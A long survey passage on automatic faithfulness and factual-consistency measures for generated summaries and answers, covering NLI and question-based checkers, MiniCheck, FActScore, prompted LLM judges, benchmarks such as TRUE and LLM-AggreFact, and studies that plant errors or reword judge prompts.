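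Raha and colleagues compared the mismatched answers with the errors annotators had found in FRANK's news summaries. The mismatches corresponded to 92% of relation errors and 86% of entity errors, but only 34% of coreference errors. A question usually has to name the person it is about, so writing one may settle what an unclear "he" or "they" refers to without anyone noticing.

### Checkers trained on artificial errors

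Entailment and question-based measures mostly reuse models built for other tasks. A checker is trained directly to judge whether a document supports a claim, using documents paired with labeled claims. Human labels cost too much to collect in large numbers, so researchers have generated synthetic ones.

Kryściński and colleagues trained one of the first checkers, FactCC, on sentences taken from news articles. A sentence counts as supported if it is unchanged or if software has translated it into another language and back. To make an unsupported sentence, a program negates a verb or swaps a name, number or pronoun, taking new names and numbers from the same article. If the report about Schlafly contained the number 87 anywhere, a swap could produce the error in the summary. The program also repeats or deletes words at random so that the checker learns to ignore clumsy writing. FactCC reads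 the whole article together with the sentence and labels the sentence as supported or unsupported.

Every claim these rules produce starts out as a single source sentence, so FactCC is not trained on claims that combine several. Kryściński and colleagues had pointed out that summaries contain such claims, but they considered the limitation acceptable because the summarisers of 2019 mostly paraphrased single sentences. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) adds that rules can hardly imitate every kind of error. Some of the artificial errors are also too easy to detect. For example, one swap turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks wrong even without the article.

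*MiniCheck* (2024) uses language models to create examples that require combining sentences. The procedure starts from a claim, such as that Schlafly died at the age of 92.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, here just one.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined, for example that she was born in August 1924 and that she died in September 2016.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes both sentences but does not state the conclusion. The document supports the claim.
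4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the two sentences left out. The pair becomes an unsupported example if GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information is not enough.

The checker is therefore given the same claim with two similar documents and opposite labels, and can't get both right by judging the claim alone. A second method starts from real documents: GPT-4 summarises a third of a document in one sentence, and the researchers then remove source sentences one at a time and relabel the facts in the summary.

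The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, was trained on these and on 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI, an existing NLI dataset. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples. The ANLI pairs probably help MiniCheck catch errors like the one about Schlafly's age, because the unsupported claims in the synthetic examples mostly lack evidence in the document rather than contradict it. GPT-4 supplied many of the synthetic labels, so MiniCheck may have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes.

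MiniCheck can combine sentences within a document, but it still applies the maximum rule across documents, on the assumption that one document is enough to support each claim. If one retrieved document gave Schlafly's date of birth and another her date of death, the claim about her age would still fail. The researchers say users could join the documents, but they found no need to in the datasets they studied. Newer versions can take in much more text at once. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Mujahid and colleagues tested, accepts 32,000 tokens.

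### Splitting a text into single facts

Any of these checkers can work on units smaller than a sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had language models write biographies and split each one into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the percentage of these facts that a chosen source supports. Here the source was Wikipedia, which the models did not receive, but the method works equally well with a supplied document.

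The Schlafly summary might split into four facts: she was American, she was a conservative activist, she has died, and she died at 87. The source supports three, so the score is 75%. Splitting the summary shows which detail is wrong and distinguishes this summary from one that is wrong throughout. This matters in practice because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in the 2023 study mixed supported and unsupported facts.

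The score treats all facts as equally important and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports them. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version that uses open models, keeps both assumptions. Because facts count equally, the percentage depends on how finely the text is split, as it does with human annotators. If "American conservative activist" were one fact, the Schlafly summary would score 67%.

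*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) combines splitting with a stricter rule. A small language model extracts the claims. The system then divides the source in five ways, from one chunk to sixteen, which gives up to 31 chunks in total, and an NLI model compares each claim with all of them. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability. This fixes the weakness in SummaC's rule, because a sentence that contradicts the claim now counts even if another seems to support it. If any claim scores zero or below, the system flags the whole text. The claim that Schlafly died at 87 would score about −0.93, so the system would flag the summary.

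The system treats unsupported additions less strictly than contradictions. If no chunk supports or contradicts a claim, its score is close to zero but may be slightly positive, and the system then combines all the scores with a geometric mean (for n claims, the nth root of their product). Suppose an added cause of death scores 0.01 and every other claim scores 0.95. With four claims, the mean is 0.30, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the system flags the text. A longer text can pass with the same addition, since with ten claims the mean is 0.60.

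On news summaries, the system caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful texts, depending on which model extracted the claims. An NLI model that judged each summary whole caught 52%. But only 58% to 64% of the summaries the system flagged were unfaithful, compared with 83% for the whole-text model. By the count in *TRUE*, about 52% of the summaries in this dataset are unfaithful, so a system that flagged every summary would catch all the unfaithful ones and be right about 52% of the time, which is only somewhat worse than the new system. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, and they note that their comparison can't separate the effect of splitting from that of using several chunk sizes.

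The more claims a text contains, the more likely a checker is to reject a supported one. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, each independently, will reject 64% of fully supported texts with twenty claims. Splitting a text into claims also introduces errors. A claim such as "she was 87" may be separated from the name "she" refers to and then conflict with another woman's age in the source. Oukelmoun and colleagues consider pronouns that have lost their referents the main bottleneck in their system, and warn that the model that extracts the claims may also omit or distort them.

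Splitting sentences into separate facts may not be worth the extra work if the checker can handle several facts at once. In the MiniCheck study, splitting changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and lowered that of the best MiniCheck model from 74.7% to 73.3%. AlignScore and the simpler SummaC each gained about one percentage point. Most sentences split into two to four facts, so the amount of checking rose by a similar factor. Splitting is still useful for showing a reader which part of a sentence failed the check.

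### Prompted judges

A general language model can check support without special training if it receives the source, the text and instructions. The instructions determine what kind of answer it gives, so a good judge could return quite different results for the Schlafly summary under different instructions.

| Prompt | Result for the Schlafly summary |
|---|---|
| Is the summary fully supported, yes or no? | No |
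| Rate its consistency from 1 to 5 | Perhaps 2, perhaps 4 |
| Label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information | Three claims supported, the age refuted |
| Label each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported | 75%, or 87.5% if the age gets half credit |

A yes-or-no prompt fits the strict rule but does not show where the error is. With a scale, the judge has to decide how much one wrong number matters, which is also a problem for human raters. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the three-way labels, which separate errors from additions.

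*WinSyn* (2026), a system for evaluating businesses' question-answering systems, uses the last kind of prompt. The judge splits an answer into claims and gives half a point for each one that the evidence relates to but does not fully confirm. A lenient judge could give half a point for "died at the age of 87", because the source confirms the death. Min and colleagues had avoided partial labels because people may disagree about what they mean. The judge must also count common knowledge as supported, even without evidence. This is convenient for statements such as "Paris is in France", but it also means that true additions count as supported when a strict definition would exclude them.

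Other prompts use different standards for support. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on understanding long documents, has the judge label each fact separately as consistent or not, and incomplete evidence counts as a failure. The judge in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) accepts a document if it establishes the claim's "core assertion". That works for small claims, but in the unsplit Schlafly sentence the core assertion could be that she died, and the wrong age might pass. This prompt does handle scattered evidence better than the maximum rule, because if no single document is enough, the judge may decide that several support the claim together. It could therefore combine the two dates in the obituary example.

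Even small changes to a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. Some judges also receive human-labelled examples, as in FaithJudge, a system for comparing how often models write unsupported summaries.

Cost was the main argument for trained checkers. At 2024 prices, checking the 13,000 claims in MiniCheck's test set cost $107 with GPT-4, $165 with Claude 3 Opus and $0.24 with the best MiniCheck model. Splitting the claims first would have raised the cost with GPT-4 to $212. Costs also rise with the length of the text. A biography of 110 to 150 words in the FActScore study contained 26 to 41 facts, and checking each fact against five passages separately takes 130 to 205 calls. A judge that checks all the claims in one call avoids much of this expense. Oukelmoun and colleagues concede that a single call to a model with the whole source might be faster than their chain of small models,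 which they did not time.

Trained checkers and prompted judges were both still in use in 2026. In November 2025, Mujahid and colleagues chose six measures because they were widely used: the two versions of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (which asks a trained model questions about quality) and BARTScore (which measures how probable a summary is given its source). In August 2026, Oukelmoun and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3, an NLI model with 435 million parameters, and named MiniCheck as the closest competitor they had not yet tested. Raha and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 from five large models because its questions and answers agreed most often with those of the others. *DocScope* in May and *WinSyn* in September used prompted judges that check one fact or claim at a time. Few of these papers compare trained checkers with the strongest judges of late 2026, so the large price gap of 2024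 is a poor guide to which is now better value.

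## How well automatic measures agree with people

Two studies from 2020 tested measures of support against human labels, and their results seem to contradict each other. Maynez and colleagues compared several measures with their annotators' judgements of BBC summaries. An entailment model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the judgements, while a question-based measure's scores had a correlation of 0.04. Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 for QAGS, their own question-based measure, and no more than 0.30 for any other measure they tested.

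### Why the early studies disagreed

The 0.55 comes from CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, the dataset that Maynez and colleagues used, QAGS reached only 0.17.

| Measure | XSum (Maynez) | XSum (Wang) | CNN/DailyMail (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore, which matches words by meaning | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Questions | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Entailment | 0.43 | – | – |

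Every measure Wang and colleagues tried did worse on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. XSum summaries paraphrase more, and they so often mention details missing from the articles that the researchers restored each article's opening sentence. Even the correlation of 0.17 therefore comes from an easier version of the task. The annotators also agreed less on XSum (an alpha of 0.34, against 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail), and noisy labels lower any measure's correlation.

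Maynez and colleagues suspected that the components of their question-based measure were unreliable. The question generator was trained on human writing but applied to machine summaries, and its questions could repeat a summary's errors. One summary described Leeds United coming from two goals down to beat Huddersfield Town in the first round of the EFL Cup. When the question was which team Leeds beat in that round, the answering model gave Huddersfield from both the summary and the article. The answers therefore matched, although annotators had marked part of the summary as unsupported.

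Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that component quality is less important. A better answering model did not raise the correlation on either dataset. A much weaker question generator lowered it from 0.55 to 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail and made no clear difference on XSum. The number of questions may matter more. QAGS uses 20 questions per summary, and its correlation on CNN/DailyMail fell to 0.42 with five. Maynez and colleagues had about 1.5 per summary, which is very few to base a score on.

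Most of the conflict seems to come from the data. The correlation of 0.17 for QAGS on XSum is based on only 239 summaries, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.30, so QAGS may have been nearly as weak on that dataset as the measure Maynez and colleagues tried.

### TRUE's comparison across eleven datasets

*TRUE* compared both approaches in 2022 by testing 12 measures on 11 datasets: five of summaries, three of replies in conversations, two of fact-checking claims and one of paraphrases. Each text has a single yes-or-no label, and the paper evaluates the measures using AUROC on individual texts instead of correlations between systems' average scores.

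The table leaves out the two fact-checking datasets, because SummaC's NLI model had trained on one of them, which includes examples from the other.

| Measure | How it works | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Entailment, whole texts | 0.82 | 0.73–0.89 |
| SummaC, simpler version | Entailment, sentence pairs | 0.81 | 0.71–0.89 |
| Q² | Questions | 0.81 | 0.69–0.90 |
| BARTScore | Probability of the text | 0.72 | 0.54–0.86 |
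| QuestEval | Questions | 0.71 | 0.56–0.84 |
| BLEURT | Learned similarity | 0.71 | 0.57–0.86 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words | 0.71 | 0.50–0.88 |
| FactCC | Checker trained on artificial errors | 0.67 | 0.55–0.76 |
| F1 | Shared words | 0.64 | 0.46–0.86 |

Both early results hold up for the kind of summary each one studied. On the summaries from Maynez and colleagues, the ANLI model scored 0.78 and Q² scored 0.69. The ANLI model led by more on the XSum summaries from Wang and colleagues, 0.84 to 0.71, but Q² was slightly ahead on their CNN/DailyMail summaries, 0.84 to 0.82.

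QuestEval also uses question answering but did no better than BERTScore, so the general approach matters less than the quality of the implementation. Model size also matters. The ANLI model has 11 billion parameters, and a smaller version of it averaged 0.77.

Testing a measure on a single dataset can be misleading. On BEGIN, which contains replies based on Wikipedia, counting shared words scored 0.86 and beat every entailment and question-based measure, because the supported replies share far more words with their sources than the unsupported ones do. On the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, the same word count scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

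The three best measures were all less accurate when the source exceeded 200 tokens, including SummaC, which was designed to handle long texts. The decline was modest, and the ANLI model and Q² still scored above 0.82 on sources of more than 500 tokens.

The researchers also read 180 texts that at least one of the three best measures had misjudged. Twenty-one contained a subtle error, such as a reply calling "philately" a French word when the source calls it the English version of one. Some measures also rejected a conversational reply that began "I've never heard of stamps" and then defined philately correctly, probably because no source can support a remark about the speaker. Ten of the 62 misjudged conversational replies were like this. The human label was wrong in another 62 of the 180 texts. The researchers found only 10 wrong labels in 100 texts drawn at random, so wrong labels are more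 common among a measure's apparent mistakes than in the data as a whole.

Averaging the scores of the three best measures raised the AUROC to 0.86. The measures tend to fail on different texts, so the other two scores can often offset one measure's error.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

AUROC can be computed without choosing a cut-off, but anyone who wants to block unsupported claims has to choose one. LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced by the MiniCheck researchers, therefore tests yes-or-no verdicts. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that each item in the benchmark has one or more documents, a claim and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. The claims come from 11 datasets of summaries, answers and other texts, mostly written by language models. The benchmark's rules forbid tuning a measure's cut-off to a particular dataset, although the maintainers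 recommend that users try this in practice.

A measure's score is the average of its balanced accuracy on each of the eleven datasets, which count equally despite being very different in size. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 29,320 claims in the test set, of which 16,371 come from RAGTruth and only 558 from AggreFact-CNN. Of those 558, 57 are unsupported. Changing the verdict on one of these 57 claims changes the overall score by 0.08 points, over 20 times as much as changing the verdict on an unsupported claim from RAGTruth.

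Each claim in AggreFact-CNN is a whole summary of about three sentences, whereas most claims in the benchmark are single sentences. One wrong detail makes the summary unsupported.

### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, examined what the benchmark's average doesn't show. They ran GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, using the two GPT models as general models, on the validation set. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets.

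GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had similar average scores, 76.2% and 77.4%, but often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims both models rejected by the number at least one rejected. For example, if each rejects 30 claims and 20 are the same, the overlap is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The measured overlap was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. A developer who reads the rejected claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore see quite different claims depending on which model checked them.

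Balanced accuracy also does not show whether a measure is worse at recognising supported claims or unsupported ones. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both scored about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B recognised about 53% of the supported claims and 68% of the unsupported ones.

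To see how much the direction matters, suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and two measures check them.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims recognised | 90% | 75% |
| Unsupported claims recognised | 70% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Claims rightly rejected | 70 | 85 |
| Claims wrongly rejected | 90 | 225 |
| Reported error rate | 16% | 31% |

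The true rate of unsupported claims is 10%. Both measures overestimate it, B by a factor of three. Because most claims here are supported, wrongly rejecting even a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct rejections. Only 44% of the claims that A rejects are actually unsupported, and only 27% of those that B rejects.

Godbole and Jia found gaps of this size in practice. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck both had a balanced accuracy of about 69%. People judged 19% of one summarising system's sentences unsupported, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6% and MiniCheck 31%. The gaps were much wider under the strict rule. People found at least one unsupported sentence in 49% of that system's summaries, compared with 19% for GPT-4 Turbo and 79% for MiniCheck.

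### Correcting a reported error rate

Someone who knows how often a measure errs can work back to the true rate. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of supported claims that the measure recognises, and u the share of unsupported claims that it recognises. The rate it reports, r, combines real errors with false alarms:

r = p·u + (1 − p)(1 − s).

Solving for p gives

p = (r + s − 1) / (u + s − 1).

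The corrected rate is (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) for measure A and (0.31 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) for measure B. Both equal 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%, which is the true rate.

The formula assumes that the measure has the same error rates on the new claims as on the labelled claims used to estimate s and u. If A correctly classified only 88% of the new system's supported claims, its result would be 17.8%, and the corrected figure would be 13%.

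Godbole and Jia tested this formula and two other corrections with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth, which has texts by six language models. One of the other corrections chooses the cut-off that makes the reported error rate match the labelled one, and the other chooses the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy. They used the labelled claims from one model to correct the error rates of the other five, and repeated this with each model in turn. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

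| Texts | No correction | Formula | Cut-off matching the labelled rate | Cut-off with best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the labelled rate helped on all four. The formula usually made the estimates worse, mainly because it was calibrated on a model that made very few errors. People had found only 0.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims unsupported in the CNN/DailyMail summaries. When Godbole and Jia used those claims for calibration, the formula raised the average error from 4.5 points to 65.6. So few unsupported claims give a very poor estimate of u. If measure A caught only one of five by chance, the estimate of u would be 0.20 instead of 0.70, and the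 formula would turn the reported 16% into 60%. With Llama 2 13B, which had an error rate of 9.6%, the formula halved the average error to 1.8 points.

A cut-off with higher balanced accuracy can give a less accurate error rate, because balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much weight as all the supported ones. It can therefore favour a cut-off that catches more errors but raises many false alarms. If a new cut-off changed measure A's rates to 80% and 85%, its balanced accuracy would rise from 80% to 82.5%, but the error rate it reported would rise from 16% to 26.5%.

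### Comparing systems

A measure that exaggerates every system's error rate could still rank the systems correctly. If measure A made errors at the same rates on every system, it would keep the systems in order but shrink each difference between two systems to 60% of its true size, because u + s − 1 is 0.60.

Automatic measures' errors vary with the system being evaluated. In the CNN/DailyMail summaries, people found 9.6% of Llama 2 13B's claims and 13.5% of Mistral 7B's unsupported, whereas Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged similar shares for both, 15.7% and 16.2%.

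Godbole and Jia tested whether scores from GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B show the same differences between systems as human labels do. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%. In each disagreement, either the scores or the human labels showed a statistically significant difference, but not both. Neither measure scored a system significantly higher when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. For most of the pairs tested, the human labels showed no significant difference, so these results are mainly a reason not to read much into small differences.

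### Copied wording and paraphrase

All five measures relied heavily on shared wording. Godbole and Jia sorted the claims by the share of their adjacent word pairs that also appear in the document. Among the summaries and long answers with the most copied wording, the measures caught only about half of the unsupported claims. They also rejected more of the supported claims that were worded differently from the document. A system that paraphrases well can therefore look less faithful than one that copies the source but changes a detail.

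Splitting documents into chunks causes a related bias. When Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on long documents in 500-token chunks, it accepted fewer claims, especially those whose matching words were in different chunks. The largest drop was on WiCE, which tests claims from Wikipedia against the pages they cite. On WiCE's longer documents, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 84% to 63%.

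### Checkers and judges in 2026

Newer models have overtaken all five of these measures on LLM-AggreFact, but scores have risen by only about two points. In mid-November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model. It is a decision model, a new type that answers a closed question with a probability and writes no text.

Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report 79.51% for their system and 79.45% for nimble-v4-max. A different verdict on a single unsupported AggreFact-CNN claim would reverse that order. The 95% interval around their system's score is two points wide and includes the five best published averages.

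GauntletScore uses two decision models to check parts of each claim, and adds a general model unless both classify the claim as supported with high confidence. Hobbs and Hinson report its two kinds of error separately, and do the same for one of the decision models used alone.

| Dataset | Supported claims recognised, GauntletScore | Supported claims recognised, one model | Unsupported claims recognised, GauntletScore | Unsupported claims recognised, one model |
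|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 95% | 97% | 58% | 37% |
| Media interviews | 91% | 98% | 58% | 47% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 65% | 77% | 85% | 75% |
| WiCE | 71% | 88% | 93% | 83% |
| Average of all 11 | 82% | 89% | 77% | 67% |

The faults that Godbole and Jia described remain. On AggreFact-CNN, where a summary is typically right except for one detail, GauntletScore misses 24 of the 57 unsupported summaries and the single model misses 36. *Averaging Bias* found that some labels in this dataset are wrong, so the true figures are uncertain. On XSum, where summaries paraphrase heavily, GauntletScore rejects a third of the supported ones. A sample of its errors on WiCE included fair paraphrases and claims with a trivial detail missing, but AI agents reviewed that sample and nobody checked their work.

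Combining measures also seems to help less than it did in 2022. GauntletScore reached 80.0% on a sample of 2,992 claims, while its general model alone, asked one question per claim, reached 79.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September 2026, on the same 495 claims, 45 from each of 11 datasets. Their balanced accuracy was nearly identical, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, but they disagreed on 15% of the claims. Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%, but Astra also rejected more of the supported claims. Astra labeled 50% of all the claims unsupported, compared with 42% for Jev and 40% for people.

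Jev's 42% is close to the true figure of 40% only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel at that rate. If both models kept the same error rates on a collection where 10% of the claims were unsupported, Jev's estimate would be about 24% and Astra's about 33%.

Specialised models are still much cheaper than general ones. Checking 1,000 claims cost $8.93 with Astra and about five cents with Jev. Do Rosario and Atef instructed Astra to answer without writing out any reasoning. A higher reasoning setting raised its score by only 0.3 points, but they did not test a prompt that asked for reasoning, which might have done better.

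Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the claims, three times as many as one would expect if their errors were unrelated. These claims may be hard for current models, or their labels may be wrong. Until someone rechecks the labels, it is unclear how much models can still improve on the benchmark.

A measure that does well on average can also do poorly on particular kinds of text. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that its checker, a 2024 version of MiniCheck, had an AUROC of 0.95 on RAGTruth's question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 on its other two kinds of text. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of 20 answers, a metric called RAGAS agreed with the author's verdicts on 15. But it found fault with all 20, including the five the author considered clean, so this agreement doesn't show that it can tell clean answers from faulty ones.

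## Experiments that plant errors or change the judge's instructions

Comparing a measure with human labels shows how often the measure is wrong, but rarely why. A summary might score low because it contains an error or because it shares few words with the source. To find out which, researchers change one thing at a time, such as a fact in the text or the wording of a judge's prompt, and see whether the score changes as it should.

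### Adding errors step by step

*GO FIGURE* (2020) set the condition, among others, that a metric's score should fall as the errors in a summary increase. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues note in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L sometimes failed this condition by giving higher scores to summaries with more errors.

Gharsallah and colleagues test newer methods on answers to 100 questions that people typed into Google. They turn each correct answer into five versions.

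1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer. This is the version without errors.
2. Software marks the names, numbers and other details in it, leaving out any that the question already contains.
3. A language model ranks these details by importance, and the program keeps the top 80% or so.
4. The program divides them into four groups, each mixing important and minor details.
5. A language model makes one more group plausibly wrong in each new version, which also keeps the earlier errors.

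In an answer about US Independence Day, the first faulty version moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second changes the year to 1781, the third calls the federal holiday an unofficial event, and the fourth changes British rule of the colonies to Spanish rule. The first edit is imperfect because the text still says that Congress voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", which conflicts with the August date, so a judge could spot a problem without checking anything.

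Each method scores the versions against the original correct answer, which serves as the source. In the table, Pearson correlation measures how steadily scores fall from one version to the next, and Kendall's tau measures whether they put the versions in the right order. The ideal for both is −1.

| Method | Models | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge scores the whole answer | Six open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
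| RAGAS splits the answer into claims and checks them | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| A language model splits the answer and an NLI model checks the claims | Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.82, −0.83 | −0.96, −0.94 |

Splitting answers into claims seems to help even with the same language model. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the answers. But the test favours methods that score the share of correct claims, because the versions differ in how many facts are wrong. A perfect checker applying the strict rule would give the correct version 1 and the other four 0. Its Pearson correlation would be −0.71, within the judges' range, and its Kendall's tau would be about −0.63, worse than any judge's. The results are therefore most useful to someone who wants a graded score. They also cover older models, since the experiments first appeared in French in 2025.

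### Harmless edits and empty phrases

A good measure should also ignore changes that don't affect support. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested QuestEval, the trained version of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini.

They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the summary's relative length. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and right about its label, and as hard if the classifier was confident and wrong. All six measures had a lower AUROC on the hard summaries, which suggests that they rely partly on the same features. However, summaries with wrong human labels would also tend to end up in the hard group, where they would lower the AUROC of even a perfect measure.

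Ramprasad and Wallace's second experiment used summaries containing an error, which people had corrected with as few changes as possible. It compared how scores changed after these corrections and after rewrites meant to keep the meaning. QuestEval scores barely changed after corrections, and some measures' scores changed more after a rewrite than after a correction. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to the uncorrected summary often raised scores as much as correcting it did. The GPT judge did best. Its scores rose after corrections and changed little otherwise.

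Copying from the source can raise a summary's support score without making the summary more accurate, and so can adding a stock phrase. Ramprasad and Wallace found that "document discusses" was one of the word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries. They then added to summaries either the fragment "The document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. This raised scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a real correction did, but hardly changed the GPT judge's scores. The increase was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models and those by small ones.

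The table shows examples that the researchers chose because they were striking. The last column is a calculation from their figures.

| Measure | Claim | Claim alone | Added words alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | Byte pair encoding helps confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
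| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4's UK release date | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC | 147 people are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, averaging the sentence scores explains the whole increase. Using the lowest sentence score instead would have left the claim about water at 0.005. AlignScore and SummaC rose by more than averaging can explain, so the added words must also have had some other effect.

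The GPT judge had a different weakness. Its own knowledge seems to interfere with its ratings. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to support a false claim, it rated the true but unsupported claim above the false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With ordinary documents, it rated an unsupported claim above a supported one in only 0.2%. Still, 3.1% is a weak basis for the paper's conclusion that GPT models "often" fall back on their own knowledge.

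Mujahid and colleagues later repeated the rewriting test on long documents, without a prompted judge. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but they fell when a rewrite expressed the same meaning with a negation, especially in summaries of court judgments. UniEval had trouble with negations in all three collections. MiniCheck's scores may have changed least partly because its average on stories and scientific papers was below 0.2 before any rewriting, which left little room to fall. In both studies, language models wrote the versions meant to be harmless, and some of these may contain real errors.

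### Rewording the judge's prompt

Prompted judges may resist empty phrases, but their scores depend on the wording of their instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase existing prompts for several rating tasks, four times each. Five models then scored the same texts with every version. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for the agreement between scores.

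| What varied | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Nothing: judges repeated the same prompt | 0.89 |
| Wording, human annotators | 0.80 |
| Wording, judges rating whether evidence supports an answer | 0.69 |
| Wording, judges rating whether an answer is correct | 0.47 |
| Wording, judges rating overall quality from 1 to 10 | 0.28 |

Support was the most stable task, although its figure ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Subasic and colleagues do not give a separate figure for summary consistency, but they print the five prompts for it.

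Those prompts are not quite equivalent. The original asks for a rating from 1 to 5 without defining the middle scores. One rephrasing defines 4 as "minor inaccuracies" and 1 as "contains hallucinations", so a summary with one small invented detail meets both definitions. Another reserves 1 for major hallucinations or contradictions and includes a reference summary. When people rated whether the prompts in the study asked for the same task, the average score was 76 out of 100. Some of the disagreement between the judge's scores may therefore reflect real differences in the instructions.

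Rewording the judge's instructions can also change which system looks best. When judges rated the quality of four models' summaries on SummEval, the rankings from different prompts had an average Kendall's tau of 0.64, and 40% of rank positions changed between prompts. The top model changed under two of the four rephrasings. With 100 examples per task, models of similar quality could easily swap places after small score changes.

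No wording was consistently best, but combining all five helped. The next table shows correlations with human ratings on three collections of conversations. "Majority only" excludes items for which fewer than three prompts produced the same score.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five | Majority only | Majority, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
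| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the majority rule, but much of its advantage comes from leaving out difficult items. On rating scales, 41% of items never reached a majority. When the researchers put those items back, the rule did worse than simple averaging on two of the three datasets. Averaging improved on the original prompt every time and gave every item a score.

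It also takes five calls per item. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when one call would be enough, which reduced the average to about two. They did not test whether asking the same question five times, with some randomness in the answers, would work as well.

### Do the reasons drive the verdict?

Many judges explain their verdicts, which helps only if the explanation depends on the texts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by changing the labels on summaries but not the summaries themselves. In most of the experiments, a judge compared two paraphrases by the same language model, so it had no good reason to prefer either. The researchers hid the labels, labeled one summary as a language model's work and the other as traditional software's, swapped those labels, or added meaningless official-looking badges.

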